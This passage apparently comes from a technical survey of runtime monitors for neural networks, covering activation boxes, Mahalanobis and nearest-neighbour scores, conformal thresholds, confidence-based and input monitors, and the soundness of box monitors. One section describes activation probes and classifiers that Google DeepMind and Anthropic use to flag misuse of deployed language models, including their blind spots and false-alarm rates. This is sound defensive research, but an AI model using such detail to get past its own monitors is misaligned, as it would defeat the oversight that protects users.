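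*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines Gaussian ranges with the clustering that box monitors use. The program first divides a class's activation vectors into groups, then fits a Gaussian range to each neuron's values in each group. In the example, the first neuron's range becomes 0.006 to 0.294 in the low group and 0.64 to 0.84 in the high group. An activation of 0.58 lies outside both, as it did with two small boxes.

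Dario and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 90% of correctly classified inputs pass and the other 10% raise false alarms. They note that they also designed and tested these monitors to catch the network's errors, whereas the 2021 tests counted only unfamiliar inputs. On 6 of 11 test sets for a CIFAR-10 network, the best monitor was a multivariate Gaussian without clusters, which describes all the neurons jointly. This suggests that modeling how neurons vary together can help more than clustering.

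In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues extended a monitor for classifiers to object detectors.

### Mahalanobis distance

Two activations can each be normal but form an unusual combination. Suppose two neurons both have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A new input produces activations of (6.5, 3.5). Each is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the three-sigma rule accepts them, and so would a two-sigma range. But one neuron is high while the other is low, which almost never happens with familiar inputs.

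The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. As Cheng and colleagues recount, Lee and colleagues used it to detect unfamiliar inputs. For an activation vector $v$,

$$M(v) = \sqrt{(v - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each neuron varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions in which familiar vectors vary little. With a single neuron, the distance is the size of the z-score. With two neurons of equal variability and correlation $\rho$, it works out as

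$$M^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

For (6.5, 3.5), the z-scores are 1.5 and −1.5, so $M^2 = 8.55/0.19 = 45$ and the distance is 6.7. For (6.5, 6.5), where the neurons rise together, $M^2 = 0.45/0.19 \approx 2.4$ and the distance is 1.5. If the activations are Gaussian, 99% of familiar vectors have a squared distance below 9.2, so a monitor that uses 9.2 as its threshold rejects the first vector and accepts the second.

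The threshold depends on the number of neurons. In a layer of 40, a typical familiar vector has a squared distance of about 40, because the deviations of all 40 neurons are added together, and the 99% threshold for Gaussian activations is 63.7. Unlike the three-sigma rule, this threshold accounts for the number of neurons, but it still assumes that activations are Gaussian. Setting the threshold from the distances of held-out familiar inputs usually works better.

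The reference consists of one mean vector per class and a covariance matrix, either one per class or one shared by all classes. Each matrix has 820 distinct entries for 40 neurons, 3,570 for 84 and about 2.1 million for 2,048. The program inverts each matrix once, before deployment. At runtime, the monitor multiplies the new input's deviations from a class mean by the stored inverse, and the number of steps this takes grows with the square of the number of neurons.

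Estimating such a large matrix is the method's main weakness. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, criticise the usual procedure because it estimates a high-dimensional distribution from too few observations. With 900 images of a class and 2,048 neurons, the recorded vectors do not vary in more than half of the directions, so the matrix has no inverse. Even with somewhat more images than neurons, the estimated variation in some directions is too small by chance. An ordinary new image that deviates in one of those directions then gets a large distance and causes a false alarm.

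Pooling the classes gives each estimate more data but assumes that all classes vary in the same way. In 2021, Hashemi and colleagues suggested instead fitting the joint distribution to a small subset of neurons, which makes it easier to estimate and quicker to check. They also proposed modelling each class as a mixture of several Gaussians, since a single Gaussian limits each class to a single ellipse.

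### Distance to the nearest recorded examples

A nearest-neighbour monitor stores the recorded vectors themselves, without assuming they form any particular shape. It scores a new input by the distance from its activation vector to the closest stored vector, or to the $k$-th closest. This is the same approach as the arrays of on/off patterns, but with full activations instead of single bits.

For the four vectors of Wu and colleagues, the new input (0.14, 0.13) is 0.088 from the nearest recorded vector, and the new input (0.58, 0.56) is 0.121 from the nearest. The recorded vectors are 0.175 apart in the low group and 0.141 apart in the high group. A threshold of 0.175 would therefore accept both inputs, although the small boxes reject (0.58, 0.56). A point in the middle of the empty space, such as (0.45, 0.40), is 0.319 from the nearest recorded vector and would cause an alarm. Four examples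 are too few to tell whether the boxes or the distances are right about (0.58, 0.56), which lies just outside the high group.

The choice of $k$ affects how the monitor treats rare examples. With $k = 1$, one odd training image makes every input near it count as familiar. With $k = 10$, a new input needs ten recorded vectors nearby to count as familiar, so one odd image has little influence. But the monitor will also reject a legitimate variant that occurs only five times in the training data.

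Storing every activation vector also takes space, and searching them takes time. For 50,000 images and 512 neurons, the reference takes about 100 megabytes at four bytes per activation, 32 times as much as the on/off patterns. An exhaustive search compares the new vector with all 50,000, which means computing about 26 million differences per input. Engineers can keep only a sample of the vectors or use an index, but the search may then miss the true nearest neighbour.

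### Setting the threshold with held-out data

For any of these scores, conformal prediction offers a way to set the threshold without assuming a bell curve. Engineers set aside $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in training the network or building the reference. They compute the scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ of these calibration inputs, with higher scores meaning more unusual. A new input with score $s$ gets the p-value

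$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s}{n + 1}$$

and the monitor raises an alarm if $p$ is at most a chosen rate $\alpha$. With 999 calibration inputs and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, and the monitor rejects anything above it.

As with the upper end of a box, a new input from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that its score is one of the ten highest of 1,000 is at most 1%. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. To limit alarms on correct answers, engineers should calibrate only on inputs that the network handled correctly, as Hashemi and colleagues did with their 90% threshold.

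The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With one particular set of 999 inputs, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a monitor with a target of 0.1% can never raise an alarm unless it has at least 999 calibration inputs. These inputs also have to be comparable with those in service. Consecutive frames from one drive provide much less information than the same number of independent images, and the calculation no longer applies in fog if the calibration set contains none. The calculation also places no limit on missed errors, so a random score would satisfy the 1% limit while detecting almost no errors.

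*p-DkNN* (2022) computes p-values from nearest neighbours among a network's activations. It accepts the network's answer only if the p-values clearly support it. In one experiment, the network learned three groups of points in a plane, and the unfamiliar points lay exactly between them. Inconclusive p-values caused 53% of the rejections. A separate test caused the other 47%, using a convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents that encloses a set of points. The p-values mostly caught points near the centre of the unfamiliar group, while the hull test mostly caught those at its edge.

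### Classifiers trained on good and bad examples

The references so far describe only familiar behaviour. If engineers also have labelled examples of what they want to detect, they can train a second, much smaller network or a simple formula on the activations. The monitors for missed objects by Yatbaz and colleagues are of this kind. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

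where $w$ contains one weight for each neuron and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts them so that the score is close to 1 for bad examples and close to 0 for good ones. The reference then consists only of these weights, and the check takes one multiplication per neuron. Engineers choose the alarm threshold on validation data, by weighing false alarms against missed errors.

A trained classifier can ignore unusual but harmless activations because it learns which differences matter, whereas a Mahalanobis monitor treats every departure from normal variation as suspicious. But the classifier learns only the kinds of failure in its training data, so it may give a low failure score to a new kind of input, even one far from all the training examples.

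### Probes on deployed language models

Companies that run large language models use learned classifiers to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Unfamiliarity is a poor sign of misuse because a harmful request can closely resemble legitimate security work, while a poem in a rare language is unusual but harmless. The classifier therefore needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests.

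*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect harmful cyber requests. A language model divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector of activations for each token in every layer. The team recorded these vectors at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts had labelled short harmful requests and similar but harmless questions, such as how a past data breach happened. The harmless examples also included ordinary user traffic from which the company had removed personal information.

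The probe has to combine the scores of all tokens into one score for the prompt. Taking the highest score creates the same problem as checking 40 neurons at once, because each token adds another chance of a false alarm and the long prompts in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens. A version that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 1.88% of short ordinary prompts but 43.97% of long ones. The version the team selected for further tests computes weighted averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. It flagged 1.23% of the long prompts, although its training data contained only short ones. For another version, training on long prompts took 22 times the resources.

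Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The table compares the selected probe with two language models instructed to judge the same prompts.

| False alarms on | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
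|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short harmless security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Longer harmless conversations about security | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |

The probe and Flash each missed 8.58% of short harmful requests. The probe raised more false alarms than Flash on ordinary traffic and fewer on security questions. It cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as Flash because it uses activations that Gemini computes anyway. The percentages in the last two rows are consistent with samples of only 149 questions and 61 conversations, so the difference between 11.48% and 19.67% would be 7 conversations versus 12.

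Even a false-positive rate of 0.7% is high if misuse is rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, the probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine it with a language model. The probe alone decides the prompts with very low or very high scores, and the language model judges the rest. With Flash as the language model, the combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The work informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in user-facing Gemini.

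Anthropic also uses two stages. Its first system, Constitutional Classifiers, had separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what its model Claude may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In 2025, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that monitors requiring much less computation could do about as well. It tested linear probes and classifiers made by retraining part of the model. The best method added only as much computation as one layer of the model, and on held-out test data it slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25%.

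In the newer system, a linear probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange. If it flags one, a combination of a probe and a separate classifier examines the question and the answer together. Many false alarms from the first probe are acceptable because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper about the system, reports that it uses 3.5% of the compute the older classifiers used. Since those added 23.7%, this comes to about 0.8%, which agrees with the estimate.

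The published false-alarm rate is 0.05%, measured on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Anthropic's summary describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that were refused, including any that deserved refusal. False alarms therefore affected at most one query in 2,000. The paper calls the test a shadow deployment, in which a system processes real traffic but its verdicts normally don't affect users.

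OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to decide which material its slower Safety Reasoner should assess, according to *Exstill* (2026), though it does not describe them as reading activations.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes on a language model's activations with the confidence of the model's output for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Output confidence did at least as well as the probes in every model with more than 410 million parameters. A probe can still be useful when the system has to make a decision before the model produces its first word, such as whether to look up documents, because there is no output to judge yet. For such cases, the paper recommends combining the probe with a confidence score, but it does not test the combination.

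## Monitors that watch the input or the output, and how surveys group the approaches

All the references described so far come from values inside the network. Engineers can't always read those values, for instance when a supplier delivers the network as a closed program, but they can still monitor the network's input images and its answers. Many such monitors have no reference built from recorded data, and instead use a written rule or store only an alarm threshold.

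### Simple properties of the image

An image can be suspect because it is too dark or noisy. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, fit statistical curves to basic properties of the training images. Dario and colleagues used a similar method to check for unusual images in their runway study. Their program computes the brightness, saturation, entropy (how widely the pixel values are spread) and amount of edges of every training image. It fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values in a limited range, to each property and sets limits that exclude the most extreme values, for example 1%. A new image triggers an alarm if any of the four properties is outside its limits.

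The reference is therefore four pairs of limits. It is like a box around activations, except that it bounds image properties and leaves out the extremes. It doesn't depend on the network, so it remains valid if the developers retrain the network on the same images.

If each pair of limits excludes 1% of the training images, all four pairs together exclude between 1% and 4%. The rejection rate in use can be much higher. In the runway study, the check rejected about 19% of the unaltered test images, which came from runways not in the training set. The method also does not check what an image shows, so a picture of a motorway with the brightness and edges of a typical runway picture would pass.

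Engineers can also base the limits on the network's performance. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, monitored a network that inspects photographs of welds on car axles for Renault. They varied the brightness and blur of test images, measured how well the network classified the welds, and set the limits where its performance dropped sharply. A monitor with such limits doesn't reject an unusual image that the network can handle, but engineers have to measure the limits again for every new version of the network.

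An independent laboratory tested this monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor detected 90% of the images with marked vertical motion blur, 96% of those with marked horizontal blur, 99% of those that were too dark and all that were too bright. Between 21% and 32% of its alarms, depending on the type of disturbance, were for images with little or no disturbance. The laboratory judged each alarm by how disturbed the image was, so these figures don't measure how often the network was wrong about the weld.

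### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on the same kind of images as the main network. Because the list is too short to hold every detail, the autoencoder has to exploit regularities in the training images, and it usually rebuilds other images less well. The monitor compares the $n$ pixel values $x_i$ of a new image with the rebuilt values $\hat{x}_i$, for example by the mean squared difference

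$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

and raises an alarm if this reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The weights of the autoencoder, together with the threshold, serve as the reference.

In another version, the monitor checks whether the compressed list itself is unusual. Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers have used autoencoder methods in a driving simulator to detect weather changes before the car misbehaved. They consider autoencoders more likely to detect a change in content than checks of simple image properties, because an autoencoder has to learn what the training images show.

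The autoencoder may learn different features from the network it monitors, even when both are trained on the same data. It can then reject images that the network handles well and accept images that the network gets wrong. A small reconstruction error also doesn't prove that an image resembles the training data. A plain grey image may pass because it is easy to reconstruct, even if no training image looked like it.

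### Rules about the conditions of use

If the operational design domain (ODD) is written down, a monitor can use other sensors to check whether the system is within it. In the runway study, the monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted ranges. Such a monitor uses the written specification as its reference and needs no training data. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify it because its rules are explicit. Flight tests in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) indicate that monitoring the ODD can support the performance and safety of an operation.

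The monitor can only check conditions that some sensor measures. When nobody can state the limits, a program can learn them. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a learned monitor that uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its ODD. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar method, in which a program runs the finished system in a simulator and learns a decision tree that separates safe from unsafe conditions. The program then searches for cases the tree gets wrong and runs more simulations around them. Here the decision tree is the reference, and its quality depends on how realistic the simulator is.

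Ferreira and colleagues recommend input monitoring when the ODD is clearly defined and the network is reliably correct inside it. Otherwise they prefer methods that monitor the network itself.

### Confidence scores and temperature

The simplest output monitor uses the network's own confidence. A classifier usually turns its output numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

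$$\sigma(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j}}$$

The monitor raises an alarm if the highest probability is below a threshold. It needs no record of familiar behaviour, but engineers need validation images to choose the threshold.

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, even for an image that belongs to none of the classes. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues gave a classifier for handwritten digits 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned around 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.95 would have accepted all of these.

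Hendrycks and Gimpel had described such overconfidence earlier and trained an additional detector in response. According to the tutorial, this detector uses the network's internal features, its softmax probabilities, and the error of a second branch that tries to rebuild the image from those features. Training it requires both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

Temperature scaling requires no extra network. It divides every logit by a constant $T$ greater than 1 before applying softmax:

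$$\sigma(x, T)_i = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j/T}}$$

This brings the probabilities closer together. The following example has three classes and two inputs, both assigned to the first class.

| Logits | Highest probability, $T = 1$ | Highest probability, $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, −4 | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 0.987 | 0.726 |

The first input has one plausible alternative class and one to which the network assigns almost no probability, as might happen with a 4 that looks a little like a 9. For the second input, the other two classes are equally plausible. Without scaling, the second input has the higher confidence, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects the first. With $T = 3$, the first input has the higher confidence, and a threshold of 0.75 accepts it and rejects the second.

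Temperature scaling helps only because it can change how inputs rank by their highest probability. With just two classes, that probability depends on a single difference between logits, so the ranking stays the same at every temperature, and engineers could get the same decisions by moving the threshold.

For the digit classifier, Cheng and colleagues set $T$ to 3 and the threshold to 0.6. The monitor then filtered out many of the clothing images and still accepted the digits about as well as before. Both inputs in the table would pass a threshold of 0.6, so engineers have to choose new settings for each network.

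ODIN, a method by Liang, Li and Srikant, combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. The program computes how the score of the predicted class would respond to a change in each pixel, then shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises the score:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f_c$ the output for the predicted class $c$, and $\varepsilon$ a small step size. The monitor computes the scaled probability for the altered image $x'$. The alteration is meant to raise this probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. An adversarial attack uses the same calculation in reverse, to lower the score of the right class.

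The input step requires computing a gradient and running the network a second time, which helps explain why ODIN was slower than the plain confidence score in the tests by Olber and colleagues. The original method also needs unfamiliar examples to choose its settings. Ferreira and colleagues mention a later version by Hsu and colleagues that doesn't need them.

### Energy and entropy

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (5, 0, 0) and (15, 10, 10) give the same probabilities, although the network responded much more strongly to the second input. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed as an alternative to softmax confidence, keeps this information:

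$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{x_j/T}$$

With $T = 1$, the energies are −5.01 and −15.01. The monitor treats inputs with low energy as familiar and raises an alarm if the energy is above a threshold. The method assumes that familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits, which engineers have to confirm on their own network.

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over all the classes. For probabilities $p_j$, the Shannon entropy is

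$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) have an entropy of 0.69 and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have 1.04, so the monitor can treat the second case as more doubtful even though the highest probability is the same. But entropy comes from the same probabilities as the confidence score, so if the network calls a picture of a shoe a 7 with probability 0.999, the entropy is very low too.

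The tutorial also describes a generalised entropy,

$$G_\gamma(p) = \sum_j p_j^{\gamma} (1 - p_j)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Lower values of $\gamma$ make it more sensitive to small departures from complete certainty. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with a probability of only 0.001 adds 0.50 to the sum, while a class with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.87. In a network with a thousand classes, hundreds of negligible probabilities can therefore dominate the result, and Cheng and colleagues suggest using only the classes with the highest probabilities.

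Energy and entropy methods need only a threshold, not a stored reference, though some versions combine the entropy with statistics from the training data, which serve as a reference. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that methods based on the confidence score need little computation and have shown promise for detecting new classes, covariate shift and attacks, but appear to do worse at detecting the network's actual errors. They also note that these methods are mainly suited to classifiers.

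### Disagreement between repeated predictions

A monitor can also obtain several answers for the same image and measure how much they differ. An ensemble gets these answers from separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different answer on each run, and the spread of these answers indicates its uncertainty.

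The average answer alone can hide the reason for the uncertainty. Suppose two networks each give a probability of 0.5 to "pedestrian" and 0.5 to "cyclist". Both outputs are uncertain in the same way. If one network instead gives "pedestrian" a probability of 1 and the other gives "cyclist" a probability of 1, the average is the same, but the networks disagree. Mutual information is the entropy of the average answer minus the average entropy of the individual answers. It is 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) reports that mutual information was a promising indicator of an approaching crash in driving simulator work by Michelmore and colleagues.

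These monitors have no reference, meaning no stored description of familiar inputs against which to check a new one. An ensemble stores additional trained networks, but no such description. The disadvantage of these monitors is that ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one. Agreement is also weak evidence if the networks share a blind spot. For example, networks trained on the same summer pictures may all miss a pedestrian in a winter coat.

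A monitor can also get several answers by altering the image slightly, for example by compressing it, and checking whether the network's answer changes. Yang and colleagues, as described by Rahman and colleagues, used mirror images to check programs that locate the parts of an object. If the program finds the left eye in a photograph, it should find the corresponding point in the mirrored photograph. The distance between the two results, which can be measured without labels, correlated strongly with the true error. The check would miss a systematic error that is symmetrical.

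### Consistency over time and space

In a video, a monitor can compare the network's outputs from one frame to the next. PerceMon, which Cheng and colleagues describe in the tutorial, checks the stream of detected objects against formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. The formulas can refer to each object's position, class and confidence. For example, a formula might require that an object detected with high confidence is detected again in the next frame unless it was close to the edge of the image. PerceMon becomes much slower as the number of objects in a frame rises.

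PerceMon uses formulas written by a person as its reference, so it is closer to classical runtime verification than any monitor that reads activations. The formulas define how reports about pedestrians should behave over time, but not what a pedestrian looks like.

Chen and three co-authors published a method in 2021 that builds its rules from data. Their program divides the image into regions and records attributes of the labelled training objects in each region, such as their size, in a dictionary. The dictionary might contain small pedestrians near the horizon and large ones near the bottom edge. If the network then reports a tiny pedestrian at the bottom edge, the monitor finds no matching entry and raises an alarm. The monitor also compares frames to find objects that vanish or change class.

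The dictionary is built from training data, but it records the labels rather than the network's activations. Engineers can therefore build it without running any images through the network, and they can keep it when they replace the network. They would have to rebuild it if they changed the camera's height or angle, because the same objects would then appear in different places and at different sizes.

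Checking consistency over time can't expose a mistake that persists. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, no object disappears and the monitor has no change to detect. A second sensor can expose some of these mistakes. In work that Rahman and colleagues summarise, Ramanagopal and colleagues transferred each detected object from one camera of a stereo pair to the other. An object found in only one of the two images suggested that the detector had missed it in the other. Zhou and colleagues used lidar to find the edges of the road and compared them with the road area that a network had marked in the camera image. Ferreira and colleagues consider such comparisons very powerful for tasks that involve geometry, but of little use for pure classification, because simple sensor signals contain no information about the class.

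### Learned predictors of failure

The monitors for missed objects by Yatbaz and colleagues are failure predictors, which learn from the main network's successes and failures. Rahman and colleagues trace the idea back before modern deep learning, to programs that judged whether another program had correctly located a person's limbs. They also describe Alert, a general system that predicts from an image alone whether a vision program will fail on it. For object detectors, researchers have trained models to estimate overall detection quality over a series of images, recognise false detections, or find places where the detector has probably missed an object. As with other learned classifiers, their weights take the place of the reference.

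Some predictors depend on location. Gurau and colleagues estimated how well a robot's pedestrian detector would work at a given location from its performance on earlier visits, and let the robot drive itself only where they expected the detector to work well. The reference here is a record of past performance, which does not help on a new route.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to report images in which a detector has missed a person. Both the detector, a version of YOLO, and the monitor's second source of information stay unchanged. That second source is DINO, a large general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. The monitor works as follows:

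1. It takes the detector's internal activations at three resolutions and DINO's description of the whole image.
2. Small trained networks convert both into vectors of 64 numbers, $e_1$ from the detector and $e_2$ from DINO.
3. It computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors, $s = e_1 \cdot e_2 / (\|e_1\| \, \|e_2\|)$.
4. It accepts the image if $s$ is above a threshold (0.843 in the main version, which corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees) and otherwise raises an alarm.

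Training pulls the vectors together for images in which the detector found everyone and pushes them apart for images in which it missed someone. Two random vectors with this many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the designers expected unfamiliar images to cause an alarm by default.

They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The table shows what percentage of the people in the accepted images the detector found. The unfamiliar domains include drawings, paintings, handmade figures and bad weather.

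| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of six unfamiliar domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all images accepted) | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours among the detector's activations | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Classifier that reads only DINO | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| The new monitor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the new monitor performs far better than the nearest-neighbour method, which learned only from images in which the detector found everyone and is barely better than no monitor. A missed person doesn't make an ordinary street scene unfamiliar, so looking for unfamiliar activations rarely catches the miss. The labels matter more than the angle. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier on the same two sources, the figure was still 83.7%.

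The result for unfamiliar domains is much weaker. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the monitor achieves about 85% on both familiar images and new domains, but they measured 34.2% on the new ones. The detector missed about four in five people in the accepted cartoon images, so the expected default alarm often did not occur. Even in the ordinary photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector missed 15.5% of the people. Running DINO beside the detector also adds considerable computation, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the effect on reaction time to future work.

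### Four ways of sorting the same monitors

Rahman and colleagues sort monitors by the evidence they use: past experience, inconsistencies during operation, or the network's uncertainty. They also sort the same papers by where in the pipeline the monitoring takes place. Ferreira and colleagues first separate internal mechanisms, in which the network itself produces the warning, from external ones, in which a separate component does. They then divide external monitors by whether they read the inputs, the hidden layers, the outputs or other sensors. Schotschneider and colleagues cover only external monitors and group them in a similar way. Dario and colleagues sort by the problem a monitor is meant to detect: a violation of the ODD, an out-of-distribution input, or an input outside the model scope.

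The table shows where five kinds of monitor belong in each survey.

| Monitor | Rahman and colleagues | Ferreira and colleagues | Schotschneider and colleagues | Dario and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box monitor | Inconsistency | External, hidden layers | Internal representations | OMS, features |
| Failure predictor that reads activations | Past experience | External, hidden layers | Internal representations | OMS, features |
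| Softmax confidence or entropy | Uncertainty | External, outputs | Outputs | OMS, confidence |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Uncertainty | Internal | Outputs | OMS, uncertainty |
| Consistency between frames | Inconsistency | External, outputs | Outputs | OMS, consistency |

Some differences between the surveys are only in terminology. Ferreira and colleagues call a monitor "internal" if it is part of the network, while Schotschneider and colleagues use the word for a monitor that reads the network's hidden layers. Monte Carlo dropout, however, is a borderline case, because it reads only the network's answers but works only if the network contains dropout. Checks of how much an image can be altered before the answer changes are also borderline. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one such check as input monitoring, while Ferreira and colleagues put this type of method under outputs.

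The box monitor is the best test of the four systems because its mechanism is simple and undisputed. Rahman and colleagues place it among the inconsistency checks, together with stereo cameras and lidar, because it tests whether the network's behaviour is consistent with the training data. It would fit equally well under past experience, since it uses a record of the past as its reference. Ferreira and colleagues list it under "binary layer activations", which is a mistake because a box stores ranges of continuous values.

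Schotschneider and colleagues describe the box monitor as a detector of OOD inputs. Its inventors had the same purpose in mind and tested it on classes that the network had never learned. Dario and colleagues also list it among OOD methods in their literature review, but their own classification places it in the OMS group. They argue that activations depend on both the image and the network, so unusual activations could mean either that the image was strange or that the network misinterpreted a normal one. They therefore reserve the term "OOD monitor" for programs that examine only the input or additional data about it, and want any monitor that reads the network's layers or outputs to be judged against the network's errors.

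A monitor's label affects how good it appears to be. In the runway study, a monitor that rejected every image with artificial fog would have a perfect score as an OOD detector, but most of its alarms would be false if it were judged as an OMS monitor. On/off patterns raise the same problem, because Schotschneider and colleagues list them as an OOD method, while Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka measured how often an alarm coincided with a misclassification.

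The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues also contradicts itself about data. They say they cover monitors "which do not require training-time data", yet they include boxes around activations from training, clusters formed during training, and an autoencoder. They may have meant that the monitors need no examples of failure, since the remark follows a description of methods that do. But they also include Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor for missed objects, which was trained on such examples. Among the methods they describe, the claim fits output monitors such as softmax entropy. An engineer with a finished network but no access to its training images could use one of those, but would need other suitable data to build a box monitor.

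## What a reference built from training data guarantees

When a box monitor or an on/off monitor raises an alarm, the new input is guaranteed to have produced neuron activations that no recorded input produced. Statistical monitors lack this guarantee. The alarm alone does not show that the network is unsafe on that input.

### The soundness argument

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The network's weights are fixed, so the same input always produces the same activations.
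2. The reference for a class contains the activation vector of every input recorded for that class.
3. The monitor raises an alarm only if the new vector lies outside the reference for the class that the network chose.

If a new input produces the same vector as a recorded input, that vector is in the reference by the second premise, and the monitor raises no alarm by the third. An alarm therefore proves that the new vector differs from every vector recorded for the class. By the first premise, it also proves that the new input is not one of the recorded inputs. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe a report of an unseen pattern as "always genuine" in their 2018 paper.

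An alarm proves more when the reference is enlarged. For example, if an on/off monitor tolerates a Hamming distance of 2, an alarm proves that the new pattern differs from every recorded pattern for the class in at least three neurons.

The proof does not depend on how the data are distributed, so its conclusion holds in fog as well as in sunshine. The proof does not apply to a three-sigma monitor, because such a monitor may reject some of the inputs it was built from.

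Careless engineering can still violate the proof's premises. If a team rounds the network's weights to save memory after building the reference, even a recorded image can fall just outside it. The proof also covers only the inputs that engineers kept. A training image that was filtered out because the network misclassified it can still cause an alarm.

### What an alarm leaves open

The network can be right even when the monitor raises an alarm. On MNIST with a Hamming radius of 2, the network classified roughly two thirds of the flagged images correctly.

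An alarm also doesn't prove that the input is new in any sense a person would recognise. If the highest recorded value of a neuron is 1.0, a value of 1.001 is outside the box, and a passing cloud may be enough to cause it. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* reports this problem on a laboratory race track. The vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD) and nothing unusual was happening, yet the false alarm rate could reach levels such as 1%, which the paper describes as unacceptable for automated driving.

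### What silence leaves open

If the monitor raises no alarm, the new vector lies inside the reference, but the reference also contains vectors that no training input produced. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, looked for such vectors in the corners of boxes, where every neuron is close to its lowest or highest recorded value. In their two-neuron example, one box spans 0 to 1 for the first neuron and 2 to 3 for the second, and it contains the recorded vectors (0.1, 2.9), (0.3, 2.6), (0.6, 2.3), (0.8, 2.8) and (0.9, 2.1). The monitor accepts (0.1, 2.1), although the nearest recorded vector is 0.54 away, more than half the width of the box.

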